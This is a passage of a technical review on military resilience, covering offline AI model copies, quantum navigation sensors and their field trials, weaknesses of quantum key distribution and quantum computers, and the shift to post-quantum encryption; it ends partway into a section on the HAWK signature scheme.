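Offline copies of the model, its software and its data let a force rebuild after an attack, or keep operating if a supplier disappears. The force has to keep copies from several dates, because the newest may already contain the intruder's changes. Older copies lack recent fixes, which is riskier now that AI can find flaws so quickly. Offline copies also don't help if the product is legally banned. The Pentagon's order of 6 March covered Anthropic's products themselves, so a stored copy of Claude would have had to be removed too.

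With local computing, a model runs on the vehicle or in the command post and keeps working without a network link. The model usually has to be smaller and may be less accurate, so the force should decide in advance which tasks it can handle. The enemy can also obtain the model by capturing any vehicle that carries it. Encrypting the stored file makes the model harder to copy, and a model trained only to recognise vehicles reveals less if stolen than one that also contains the force's other intelligence.

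## Why quantum sensors and clocks fail outside the laboratory

A drone that carries its own AI model can keep working when its data link fails, but it usually still relies on GPS or another satellite system to find its position. Engineers hope that quantum sensors and clocks will reduce this dependence, but the precision that makes these devices useful also makes them react to engines, electric motors and waves. Some now work on ships and aircraft, with help from ordinary sensors and a lot of software. The best-known accuracy figures often overstate their performance.

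### Jamming, spoofing and drift

Satellite signals reach the ground at a strength below −125 dBm, which is less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt, according to Scholes, Hunter and colleagues (2026) in *Field validation of GNSS-independent positioning enhancement using a wearable ultra-stable quantum magnetometer*. Jamming drowns out this weak signal with radio noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A crew usually notices jamming because the receiver loses its position. A spoofed receiver still shows a plausible position, and GPS World's *Q-CTRL demonstrates GPS-free quantum navigation in Coral Sea field trial* reports that tankers ran aground in the Red Sea after their crews failed to notice spoofing.

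*We Need A New Way To Fly In A GPS-Jammed World* (Werner, 2026) cites a CNN figure of 900 jammed commercial flights a day. A press release in The Quantum Insider's *Q-CTRL Demonstrates GPS-Free Quantum Gravimetric Navigation Demonstration in Maritime Field Trial* reports about 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Middle East, where they affected more than 1,100 vessels. That total comes from Q-CTRL, an Australian company that sells a backup for GPS, and apparently includes many events per vessel.

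The usual backup is inertial navigation. Because it works by adding up measurements, small errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is

error = ½bt².

A bias of 10 millionths of g (the acceleration due to gravity) produces a position error of about 18 metres after ten minutes and 70 metres after twenty. Over several hours the formula no longer applies, and errors in measured rotation usually matter more. A "navigation-grade" system, the kind airliners carry, typically drifts by about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour. That rate is a useful yardstick because some of the inertial systems that companies chose for comparison drifted much faster.

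Clocks also drift. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains nearly a microsecond in a day, and each microsecond adds 300 metres to a distance measured by radio. A better clock can keep receivers and radars synchronised until they get a trustworthy signal again, but it does not give a vehicle's position.

### Measuring acceleration with falling atoms

A cold-atom accelerometer uses free-falling atoms as a reference that the vehicle's motion does not disturb. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that Q-CTRL's instrument repeats up to 20 times a second.

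1. Lasers and a magnetic field trap a cloud of rubidium atoms and cool it until the atoms barely move.
2. The trap switches off, and the atoms fall freely inside a vacuum chamber.
3. A laser pulse puts each atom into a superposition of two speeds, so its two parts move apart.
4. After a time T, a second pulse sends the parts back towards each other.
5. After another T, a third pulse recombines them. A detector then measures how many atoms ended up in each of two states.

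The proportions depend on the phase, which is how far the waves of the two parts are out of step. While the atoms fall, the vehicle accelerates around them and takes along the mirror that reflects the laser. The laser light acts like a finely marked ruler fixed to that mirror, and the phase shows how the ruler moved relative to the atoms. Lellouch and Holynski (2025), in *Integration of a high-fidelity model of quantum sensors with a map-matching filter*, give the relation as

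phase = k · a · T²,

where a is the acceleration along the laser beam and k describes how fine the ruler's marks are. A typical k is 1.6 × 10⁷ per metre. With T at 10 milliseconds, one millionth of g shifts the phase by about 0.016 radian. An acceleration of 0.1 g, which a vibrating vehicle can easily produce, shifts it by about 1,600 radians. That is some 250 complete cycles, which physicists call fringes.

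The detector's reading repeats with every fringe, so a shift of 0.2 fringes gives the same reading as one of 250.2. It is like a clock with only a minute hand, which shows the minutes but not the hour.

| Time between pulses (T) | Phase from one millionth of g | Fringes from 0.1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 0.0014 radian | 22 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.016 radian | 250 |
| 20 milliseconds | 0.063 radian | 1,000 |

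Doubling T makes the sensor four times as sensitive both to the acceleration a navigator wants to measure and to shaking. Both effects come from kT², so a designer can't keep one and remove the other. The last column assumes a steady acceleration throughout the measurement. Unlike slower shaking, rapid vibration partly cancels out. In an aircraft experiment described in *Development of compact cold-atom sensors for inertial navigation* (2016), vibration of ±0.5 metres per second squared shifted the phase by ±800 radians, as the formula predicts.

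Rotation can also make the fringes fade, because if the sensor turns while the atoms fall, the two parts of each atom may not overlap properly at the end. Lellouch and Holynski simulated an instrument that compares gravity at two heights and found that its tilt had to stay below 3.3 degrees. The ship that carried Q-CTRL's sensor in 2026 rolled by up to 12 degrees. However, the simulated instrument had a T of 50 milliseconds, so its limit may not apply to one with shorter measurements.

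### Gravimeters, magnetometers and clocks

A cold-atom gravimeter is the same kind of instrument pointed straight down. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, by 15 to 40 milligals over short distances on the routes that Everitt and colleagues surveyed (a milligal is about a millionth of g). In map matching, software works out the ship's position by comparing the sequence of readings with a stored gravity map.

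The ship's own speed also affects the gravity reading, because the Earth's rotation makes a ship moving east weigh slightly less than one at rest. In the Coral Sea, an error of one metre per second in the estimated eastward speed looks like a 14-milligal change in gravity, as large as many features on the map. The software has to estimate speed and gravity together because it uses each to correct the other.

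An atomic magnetometer measures a magnetic field by its effect on atoms. Scholes and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde built one around a 6-millimetre cell of caesium vapour. One laser lines up the atoms' spins, which make each atom behave like a tiny magnet. The spins then wobble around the direction of the Earth's field, and a second laser measures how fast. Caesium spins wobble about 3.5 times a second for each nanotesla, or about 175,000 times a second in a typical field of 50,000 nanotesla.

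Magnetic navigation relies on much smaller variations caused by rocks in the Earth's crust. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that these amount to 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres. The vehicle's own interference can be 100 to 1,000 times as strong. The field also changes by about 100 nanotesla over a normal day, and a solar storm can change it by thousands.

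In an atomic clock, electronics compare an ordinary oscillator with the frequency of the atoms and correct the oscillator when it drifts. Vibration can disturb the oscillator, while heat and magnetic fields can slightly shift the frequency of the atoms. But a clock doesn't need to measure the vehicle's motion, so engineers can cushion and shield it without blocking what it measures.

### Shielding, ordinary sensors and software

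Shielding is much less useful for navigation sensors. *Metrology with Atom Interferometry* (2016) points out that an inertial sensor has to follow the vehicle's motion, so it can't be isolated from vibration. Magnetic shielding around a magnetometer would block the Earth's field too. Engineers can mount the magnetometer on a boom, away from the electronics, but a boom takes up space and may not suit a small drone.

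A more effective remedy is to pair the atoms with an ordinary accelerometer fixed to the same mirror. The accelerometer measures the shaking, and software uses its readings to identify the right fringe. The atoms then supply the fine measurement and correct the accelerometer's slow drift. *A continuous, sub-Doppler-cooled atomic beam interferometer for inertial sensing* (2021) states that the accelerometer has to predict the phase to within π/2, a quarter of a fringe. With T at 10 milliseconds, its error must stay below about 100 millionths of g. At 20 milliseconds the limit is 25 millionths, so a more sensitive atomic sensor needs a more accurate accelerometer.

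The correction isn't perfect. The laboratory system in *Metrology with Atom Interferometry* reduced the effect of vibration by a factor of up to 60. Reducing 1,600 radians by that factor would still leave about 27 radians, or more than four fringes. The correction in the aircraft experiment must have been considerably better, because its fringes remained visible.

Everitt and colleagues measured what the ordinary accelerometer and the atomic sensor each contribute during 56 hours in a laboratory. Over one second, the ordinary accelerometer was more precise, with an error of 0.78 milligals compared with 1.94 for the atomic sensor. The atomic sensor became more precise after about 20 seconds, and over nearly a day the two together drifted about 70 times less than the ordinary accelerometer alone. On the ship, readings from the ordinary sensors alone were off by 570 milligals. But if the ordinary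 accelerometer fails on a moving ship, there is no way to tell which interference fringe the atomic sensor's reading belongs to, so the two sensors can't serve as backups for each other.

Software can also remove interference. Q-CTRL's magnetic navigation system estimates the vehicle's own magnetic field during the journey and subtracts it, without special manoeuvres. In one flight that Muradoğlu and colleagues describe, a magnetometer inside the aircraft picked up 13 times as much noise as one mounted outside, but the system's position estimates were about equally accurate with either.

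Another kind of software adjusts the sensor itself. In some magnetometers, as in the accelerometer, a longer measurement is more sensitive, but its reading repeats over a narrower range of fields. Lemonwala and Niure Kandel (2026), in *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, let the navigation software choose the measurement length. In one run, it started with 51-microsecond measurements while the aircraft's position was very uncertain and later lengthened them to 733 microseconds. In runs that started with such uncertainty, adjusting the length cut the median error by 37–42% compared with the best fixed length. The flight tracks came from real US Air Force data, but the sensor was simulated, and in one to three runs out of 30 the software never found the right position.

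### DARPA's helicopter test

DARPA wants sensors that reject interference by design. Jonathan Hoffman, who runs its Robust Quantum Sensors programme, calls shields and booms "band-aid" solutions in Breaking Defense's *RoQS for a hard place*. DARPA's *Robust Quantum Sensors (RoQS)* (2025) describes four possible approaches and a drawback of each.

| Approach | Expected benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
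| Use extra quantum states so that unwanted fields cancel | Longer measurements (30 microseconds instead of 5 in one experiment) | More disturbance from fields that vary across the sensor |
| Make the atoms respond as a group | Less disturbance from nearby equipment | Unstable spins |
| Compare many tiny vapour cells | The vehicle's own field becomes visible | Lower sensitivity |
| Hold the atoms in a lattice of laser light | Resistance to vibration | The sensor measures only about 0.01% of the time |

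Each approach reduces one kind of interference but creates a new problem. The programme is paying companies, including Safran Federal Systems and Q-CTRL, to solve these problems. Q-CTRL has two contracts worth $24.4 million, according to The Quantum Insider's *DARPA Selects Q-CTRL to Develop Next-Generation Quantum Sensors for Navigation* (2025).

Each company must fit its sensor into 10 litres and show that, on a flying CH-53K heavy military helicopter, it performs as well as the best existing sensors of its type. DARPA chose a helicopter because it combines strong vibration with strong electric and magnetic fields. Laboratory tests also expose the sensors to magnetic fields of up to one millitesla, about 20 times the Earth's field and 10,000 times a 100-nanotesla anomaly. *From fragile to field-ready* (2025) announced the start of the 30-month first phase in August 2025, so the results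 should arrive in early 2028. Successful teams then get a year to adapt their sensors to a particular military system.

### Magnetic navigation in the air

Q-CTRL has published the most detailed results. In February 2025, it flew its system more than 6,700 kilometres over Australia in a Cessna light aircraft, three months after testing it in a rental van. Muradoğlu and colleagues compared the system with a high-end inertial one.

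| Journey | Speed information | Inertial error | Magnetic navigation error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 km flight, sensor inside | Airspeed | 19.3 km | 515 m | 38 times |
| 365 km flight, sensor inside | Velocity in three dimensions | 319 m | 22 m | 15 times |
| 420 km flight, sensor outside | Velocity in three dimensions | 5.1 km | 112 m | 46 times |
| 300 km flight at high altitude, sensor inside | Airspeed | 40 km | 2 km | 20 times |
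| 18 km drive, sensor inside | None | 1.2 km | 180 m | 7 times |

The 22-metre result is the best known, but it relied on detailed velocity data. The paper notes that an aircraft without satellite navigation would have only its airspeed sensors, so 515 metres is a better guide to how accurately a jammed aircraft could navigate at low altitude. The paper reports improvements of 11 to 38 times across its flights when the sensors were inside the aircraft.

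Those ratios depend on a weak comparison. A Cessna of this type covers 365 kilometres in little more than an hour, and a navigation-grade inertial system would normally drift by about two kilometres in that time. The one in the trial was off by 19 kilometres, probably because of wind, since airspeed is measured relative to the air and not the ground. Compared with a two-kilometre drift, 515 metres is still a useful improvement of about four times.

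Larger aircraft have carried similar systems for longer. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Honeywell flew one on an Embraer 170 jet between Seattle and southern Alaska. Harper (2026), in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation*, reports that after 4 hours and 23 minutes without GPS, position accuracy was 89% better than with traditional backup methods. This presumably means the position error was about a ninth as large, but the announcement does not give the error in metres. The partners planned to test the system on a military C-17 transport aircraft later that year.

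Airbus and the US company SandboxAQ tested another system for 150 flight hours. Its position error stayed within the two nautical miles that US regulators allow en route, and was within 0.34 miles 64% of the time, according to Notebookcheck's *Quantum-based MagNav delivers FAA-grade positioning without satellites*. SandboxAQ also supplied the system that flew on Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack drone in summer 2026. The drone combined magnetic and visual navigation, according to D'Urso (2026) in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*. The two complement each other because cameras work poorly in cloud and over open water, while magnetic sensors work poorly where the magnetic field hardly varies.

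The Strathclyde team got much smaller errors on foot. A person wearing the sensor on a harness walked just over 500 metres in six minutes. The estimated position was 2.8 metres off on average and 6.5 metres off at the end, compared with 41.6 metres for an estimate from a compass and an assumed constant speed. But the team had first surveyed the same field along lines ten metres apart, which an army could rarely do on enemy ground.

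### Gravity navigation at sea

Q-CTRL first tested a gravimeter with the Royal Australian Navy on the training ship MV Sycamore in 2025. The sensor was bolted to the floor of a communications room and ran for 144 hours on 180 watts without human intervention. According to *Q-CTRL’s New Maritime Quantum Navigation Solution Successfully Undergoes First Defense Trials*, a company release in The Quantum Insider, the ship's motion and engine vibration caused a total loss of signal with normal laboratory methods, and the company's software recovered it. The release doesn't include a position error, so the trial is evidence of endurance but not of accurate navigation.

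The company's Coral Sea trial in March 2026 did measure position. The UK's Royal Navy supported the trial, which took place on the 29-metre research vessel Miss Rankin. Everitt and colleagues report results for an 83-kilometre stretch that took about six hours. The error in the gravity-aided position stayed within about one nautical mile for the first 70 kilometres but was 2.2 nautical miles at the end. The inertial system alone ended up 14 nautical miles off.

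Publicity for the trial left out the less impressive final result. In its release, the company claims "one nautical mile positioning accuracy", and GPS World reports a more than tenfold improvement over the 83 kilometres, but the errors at the end give a 6.3-fold improvement. The inertial system also drifted nearly three times as fast as is typical for its grade. Compared with a typical inertial system, gravity navigation would have reduced the final error by a factor of two to three.

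The ship sailed a 280-kilometre coastal route four times, but the paper gives a navigation result for only this stretch. An autopilot kept the ship on its planned course, and the team calculated the positions from recorded data. The runs with the sensor on a gimbal, a mount that keeps it level, followed a tropical storm, and the readings became noisier when the sea was roughest. The runs with the sensor fixed to the ship took place in calmer water, so they don't show that software can replace a gimbal in heavy seas.

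Ordinary gravimeters can guide ships too. The submarine USS Memphis used them in 1998–1999 to correct its inertial system for four days without GPS. Everitt and colleagues also cite a surface ship that kept its error below two nautical miles for almost 69 hours, although its gravimeter received some satellite data. Quantum gravimeters have therefore not yet been shown to guide ships better than ordinary ones. Their main advantage may be low drift over several weeks without recalibration, which a six-hour trial could not test.

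The Royal Navy is also working with Imperial College London on a cold-atom accelerometer, which it took to the Arctic aboard the cargo ship MV Anvil Point. Neither the Royal Navy (2025) nor Duncan and Green, in *Imperial-built quantum sensor travels to the Arctic for GPS-free navigation*, gives accuracy figures. The lead scientist, Joseph Cotter, said the trial would help the team learn how to make the sensors resist shocks and "withstand life at sea".

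### Clocks for ships and radars

Atomic clocks seem closer to regular military use. In 2025, the British company Aquark tested a cold-atom clock for three days on the patrol ship HMS Pursuer. The uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur carried Tiqker, an optical clock made by the US company Infleqtion, in what the Royal Navy describes as the first underwater trial of such a device.

In a 2026 trial, two Aquark clocks supplied time to a Giraffe 1X radar on a hill near Portsmouth, according to the Royal Navy (2026). The testers then imitated jamming and spoofing, partly by misaligning timestamps, and the radar operators could see the effects. When two radars share data and their timestamps differ by a tenth of a second, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second appears in two places 25 metres apart.

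The Royal Navy's account doesn't include how far the clocks drifted. The most useful figure would be how long they stay within a microsecond of each other without satellite time, both on a ship and on land. An accurate clock can also be set to the wrong time. If a crew sets two clocks from a spoofed signal, both will keep the error.

### How a working sensor can still mislead

Companies often call magnetic and gravity navigation impossible to jam or spoof, which is nearly true from a distance because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of distance. A source that adds 1,000 nanotesla at 10 metres adds only 1 at 100 metres. Interference close to the sensor is a more realistic problem. When the Strathclyde team mapped its field, a wire fence around a young tree showed up as a sharp anomaly. Someone with access to a vehicle could hide a magnet in its cargo. Q-CTRL's software can learn a steady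 new field, but a changing one would probably be harder to remove.

A bad map can mislead even a perfect sensor. For a single magnetic reading, a rough estimate is

position error = error in the map / rate at which the field changes.

| Terrain | Good map (error of 3.5 nanotesla) | Poor map (error of 20 nanotesla) |
|---|---|---|
| Field changes by 10 nanotesla per km | 350 m | 2 km |
| Field changes by 1 nanotesla per km | 3.5 km | 20 km |

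Software estimates position more accurately when it combines many readings along a route. Using the best conventional settings, Lemonwala and Niure Kandel found that a simulated high-quality sensor had average errors of 62 to 74 metres with a good map and 110 to 176 metres with a poor one. A more sensitive sensor would help little in either case once the map is the main source of error.

Muradoğlu and colleagues note that public magnetic maps of the world have a resolution of only about three kilometres, cover the oceans poorly and include surveys made before GPS. Gravity maps made from satellite data cover the oceans better, but land can distort them within 17 kilometres of the coast. An enemy who gained access to a vehicle's computer could also alter the stored map.

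The control software is another target. *Gravity measurements below 10⁻⁹ g with a transportable absolute quantum gravimeter* (2018) describes a civilian instrument whose software tunes the lasers, selects the fringe and applies corrections. Users can also control the instrument over the internet. *SoK* (2025), a review of malware, argues that an attacker could change a quantum sensor's pulses, feedback or calibration, and that the sensor might show no obvious sign of failure if its baseline shifted. The review did not test this attack.

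Malware would probably need to change the readings only slightly. Adding 10 millionths of g to every acceleration reading would recreate the 18-metre error that an ordinary accelerometer can build up in ten minutes. Pairing the quantum sensor with an ordinary accelerometer could make this worse, because the software treats the atoms as the reference and would adjust a properly working accelerometer to match the false value.

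Software can test whether a new position is statistically plausible, but a slow drift may pass the test. A star sighting or a ground radio beacon could reveal the error, because neither uses the sensor's software. A ship's crew can check a gravimeter in port, where they know the true value of gravity, but that check would not detect malware that activates only at sea.

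## The weak points of quantum communication and quantum computers

Quantum communication relies on the same sensitivity that causes trouble for quantum sensors. That sensitivity reveals eavesdroppers, but it also lets anyone who can disturb the link stop it. Quantum computers are even more delicate and use most of their hardware to correct errors. The more urgent military problem is ordinary encryption. A future quantum computer could break it, and in 2026 AI began finding mathematical weaknesses in it.

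### How BB84 reveals an eavesdropper

Many quantum key distribution (QKD) systems use versions of BB84, a protocol that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984. It gives a sender and a receiver the same random key, which they use to encrypt messages.

1. Alice picks a random bit and one of two bases, or ways of encoding it in a photon's polarisation (the direction in which the light vibrates). In one basis, vertical means 0 and horizontal means 1. The other uses the two diagonals.
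2. Bob measures each photon in a basis he picks at random. If it matches Alice's, he gets her bit. If not, his result is random.
3. They tell each other which bases they used, but not the bits, and drop the roughly half of the photons where the bases differed.
4. They reveal a sample of the remaining bits and count how many disagree.

An eavesdropper, Eve, can measure each photon and send Bob a replacement, but she has to guess the basis. According to *Quantum Cryptography*, a textbook treatment, she causes no errors when she guesses right and 50% errors when she guesses wrong, so

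error rate = ½ × 0 + ½ × 50% = 25%.

*Quantum Bit Error Rate Analysis in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reports a simulated error rate of 24.95% when an eavesdropper intercepts every photon, averaged over 50 trials of 50,000 photons each. If the eavesdropper intercepts only a fraction f of the photons, the error rate is f/4.

Imperfect equipment also causes errors, and Alice and Bob can't tell the two kinds apart. As *Quantum Error Correcting Codes and the Security Proof of the BB84 Protocol* (2014) explains, they blame every error on Eve. They then correct the errors and shorten the key until whatever Eve may know about it is useless. With the standard method, the share of the key that is left is

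1 − 2h(Q), where h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q)

and Q is the error rate. About 61% is left when Q is 3%, 43% when it is 5%, and nothing when it reaches 11%, so the users have to abort. *The Security of Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2008) calculates a more generous limit of about 17%, but only for an Eve who does nothing more sophisticated than intercept and resend.

### Stopping the link with noise

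A saboteur can block a quantum key exchange without measuring anything. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish security authorities write in their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (2024) that because the system detects every eavesdropper, each attempt to eavesdrop becomes a denial-of-service attack, and that any other interference has the same effect.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much of Alice's light arrives. Good optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so the share of photons that survive is

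10^(−0.2 × kilometres / 10).

A stray photon gives Bob the wrong bit half the time. If 22% of his detections are strays, or about 28 for every 100 real photons, they alone raise the error rate to 11%. The table assumes that Alice sends a billion photons a second and that nothing else causes errors.

| Fibre length | Photons that survive | Arrivals per second | Stray detections per second that stop the key |
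|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1% | 10 million | 2.8 million |
| 200 km | 0.01% | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 300 km | One in a million | 1,000 | 280 |
| 400 km | One in 100 million | 10 | 3 |

Longer links are therefore far easier to disrupt. Bob's own detectors also register some false photons, which limits the range even without an attacker.

Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, reply that the attacker needs access to the link and that future networks could send keys by another route. Someone who can reach the fibre could also cut it, but a repair crew can find a cut. A little extra light added intermittently may instead look like faulty equipment.

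Keeping a stock of keys gives the users time to react. If they use one 256-bit key a minute, a megabyte of keys lasts about three weeks. They also need to decide in advance what to do when the stock runs out. If they switch to a weaker method, a saboteur who could not read the quantum link may be able to read its replacement.

### Relay stations and satellites

Ordinary fibre networks boost a weak signal by copying it, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Commercial QKD links typically reach about 100 kilometres, according to the four European authorities. At that spacing, the 2,000-kilometre line from Beijing to Shanghai would need about 19 stations between its ends.

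Each station shares a separate key with each neighbour and uses these keys to pass on the one that Alice and Bob will use. Inside the station, that key is ordinary data, so an intruder or disloyal employee at any one of the 19 stations can read it without causing quantum errors. Sending two halves of the key by separate routes and combining them at the end would force the intruder to break into both routes, at roughly twice the cost.

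Quantum repeaters would remove the need to trust the stations because they pass on the quantum state itself, but they require memories that can store quantum states for much longer than current ones. The four authorities called repeaters a subject of basic research.

Satellites avoid most of the loss because a light beam in empty space spreads out but is not absorbed. Doubling the distance in space cuts the light received to a quarter, whereas going from 100 to 200 kilometres of fibre cuts it to a hundredth. However, most of these satellites fly in low orbits and are available for only a short time each day, if the weather permits. Most are also trusted stations that hold the key. Europe's planned network, EuroQCI, will combine fibre with satellites such as Eagle-1, according to ESA's *European Quantum Communication Infrastructure (EuroQCI)*. In May and June 2026, the European Commission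 was still asking for ideas about the network's next phase, which starts in 2027 (qt.eu's *Help shape the next phase of EuroQCI*).

QKD is of little use to a moving vehicle. The four authorities consider it unsuitable for mobile devices, which leaves fixed sites such as headquarters and data centres.

### Attacks on imperfect devices

The security proof for quantum key distribution (QKD) applies to ideal equipment. In 2010, researchers demonstrated an attack called detector blinding on commercial systems. The attacker shines bright light into the receiver's detectors so that they stop responding to single photons. The detectors then react only to stronger pulses, which lets the attacker choose the result the receiver records. Because the receiver's results match the attacker's, the error rate doesn't rise.

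| Weak point | Countermeasure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light controls the detectors | Measure incoming light and watch the detectors' electrical behaviour | A new kind of pulse may escape the monitor |
| A laser pulse sometimes contains several photons, so Eve can keep one | Vary the brightness at random, so that her theft changes the statistics | The brightness settings must be accurate |
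| Light sent into Alice's device reflects back with information about her settings | Filters and one-way optical parts | Strong light may damage the parts |
| Any flaw in the detectors | Let an untrusted station in the middle do all the measuring | Alice's and Bob's light sources must still be sound |

The last countermeasure is the most thorough because nobody has to predict the detector attack. Device-independent QKD, an even stricter method, would use entanglement to test the equipment's behaviour and need few assumptions about how it works. However, Renner and Wolf call the technology preliminary.

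It is unclear how well the simpler countermeasures work. Hemmert (2024), of the German security agency BSI, listed this as an open question and asked for more practical experience with attacks. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein goes further in *EuroQCI feedback* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, saying that no QKD product has survived public attempts to attack it. He has designed several competing encryption methods, so he is not a neutral observer.

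### Four governments' positions and the replies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists five limitations of quantum key distribution (QKD) in its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. QKD does not confirm who is at the other end, needs special equipment, often relies on trusted relays, is hard to validate and is easy to disrupt. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the NSA maintained its position in an October 2026 statement and added that the security of certified equipment can erode in the field. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained its own rejection of QKD in *Quantum networking technologies* in August 2025.

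France and Germany are slightly more open to QKD. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French agency ANSSI accepts QKD as an extra layer of protection on some links. *Quantum Cryptography*, from the German agency BSI, describes a set of security requirements for one type of QKD. BSI certified this set of requirements in January 2024.

| Country | Position on QKD |
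|---|---|
| United States | Not recommended for national security systems; NSA does not expect to approve products |
| United Kingdom | No support for government or military use; other users should not rely on it alone |
| France | A few niche uses, such as an extra layer on point-to-point links |
| Germany | Niche uses only; more standards needed before products can be certified |

All four prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve.

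Renner and Wolf, physicists at ETH Zurich, answer each of the NSA's points. They concede that cost, trusted relays, flawed devices and denial of service are problems now, but expect better hardware to solve most of them. They argue that every method of checking identity needs either a secret shared in advance or a trusted third party. QKD's one advantage here is that an attacker has to defeat the identity check while Alice and Bob are making the key, because breaking it years later reveals nothing about old keys.

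That advantage shrinks once Alice and Bob use the key. For encryption that no future computer could break, they need a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and never used twice. QKD is usually too slow for that, so they use its short keys with an ordinary cipher such as AES. The four European authorities point out that this gives up the claim of absolute security.

Companies have made similar replies. *Applicability of QKD* (2023), which presents the view of the company Terra Quantum, calls most of the NSA's concerns reasonable but not severe and says QKD complements post-quantum cryptography. Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), which several equipment makers signed, welcomed the UK's acceptance of QKD in industry. Some signatories sell the equipment and the NSA has interests of its own, but neither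 fact makes their arguments wrong. QKD's supporters concede most of the NSA's engineering objections for today's devices.

The best argument for QKD is that mathematical encryption can fail suddenly. Renner and Wolf cite SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that researchers broke in 2022 using one core of an ordinary computer. The events of 2026 added more examples. But a force worried about this can combine two encryption methods based on different mathematics or deliver keys by hand, and both are cheaper than a quantum network. For the military, QKD currently makes sense at most as an additional layer between a few fixed sites less than about 100 kilometres apart.

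### Errors in quantum computers

Decoherence limits how long a quantum computer can calculate. In Google's Willow chip, whose qubits are superconducting circuits, a qubit keeps its energy for about 70 microseconds on average. Engineers can't protect a qubit's state by copying it, so they spread one logical qubit over many physical ones. They use extra qubits to check repeatedly whether neighbouring qubits match, without revealing the stored value, and software uses the results to work out which errors probably occurred.

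A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of single errors that can change the stored information without any check noticing. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors, but four in the wrong places may mislead the software. If errors occur independently with probability p, this gives

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d+1)/2).

The surface code, the most studied design, has a threshold of roughly 1% and uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits at distance d. The last three columns show the value of the formula, so only comparisons within a column matter.

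| Distance | Physical qubits | p at twice the threshold | p at half the threshold | p at a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/100 |
| 5 | 49 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/1,000 |
| 7 | 97 | 16 | 1/16 | 1/10,000 |

If the error rate of the physical qubits is above a threshold, adding more of them to a logical qubit increases its error rate. Google's team showed in *Nature* in 2025 that its Willow processor was below this threshold. Each increase of two in the code distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, to 0.143% per error-correction cycle at distance 7. If the trend continued, an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit.

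Helios, which the company Quantinuum launched in November 2025, instead uses 98 charged atoms as qubits. Operations on pairs of them fail only about 0.08% of the time, but are much slower than Willow's.

Both machines are far smaller than codebreaking requires. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in May 2025 that breaking a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week. Willow has 105 qubits. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (October 2026) said that existing machines still could not break such encryption. Most industry experts expect a machine that can, possibly as early as the 2030s, though their estimates vary widely.

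### Bursts that hit many qubits together

The formula fails if one event disrupts many qubits at once. When a particle of natural radiation strikes a superconducting chip, it releases energy that spreads and disturbs qubits over a wide area. On an earlier Google chip, this happened about every ten seconds. Enlarging the code from 17 qubits to 97 gives little protection, because a burst can cover the whole chip.

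Google redesigned Willow's qubits to resist such impacts. In a separate test with a simpler code, the team still saw bursts of errors about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles, and could not fully explain them. At that rate, more than 160 bursts could occur during Gidney's week-long calculation. A quantum computer can't resume from a backup after a crash, as an ordinary computer can, because its unknown state can't be copied. Engineers are therefore trying shielding, materials that absorb the energy, and codes that spread one logical qubit over several chips.

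No armed force is publicly known to use a quantum computer in operations. A useful machine would probably sit in a laboratory or data centre, so its military users would also depend on a network link.

### Encryption meant to resist quantum computers

Public-key cryptography lets two people agree on a key, or check a digital signature, without sharing a secret beforehand. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break both with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides hold the same key, are much less affected.

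An enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If a submarine design sent in 2026 with today's public-key encryption must stay secret for 20 years, and a quantum computer that can break that encryption appears in 2036, an enemy who recorded the message will be able to read the design ten years too early. Changing the encryption in 2030 won't protect a copy the enemy already has.

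The US standards institute NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signing data. New US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and an executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030 (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large federal agencies had completed the preparatory steps, partly because they lacked cryptography experts and lists of where they used the old methods.

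### How HAWK failed

HAWK was a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition. It relied on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The owner of the private key knows a simple description of the grid, while everyone else sees a complicated one from which the simple one should be extremely hard to recover.

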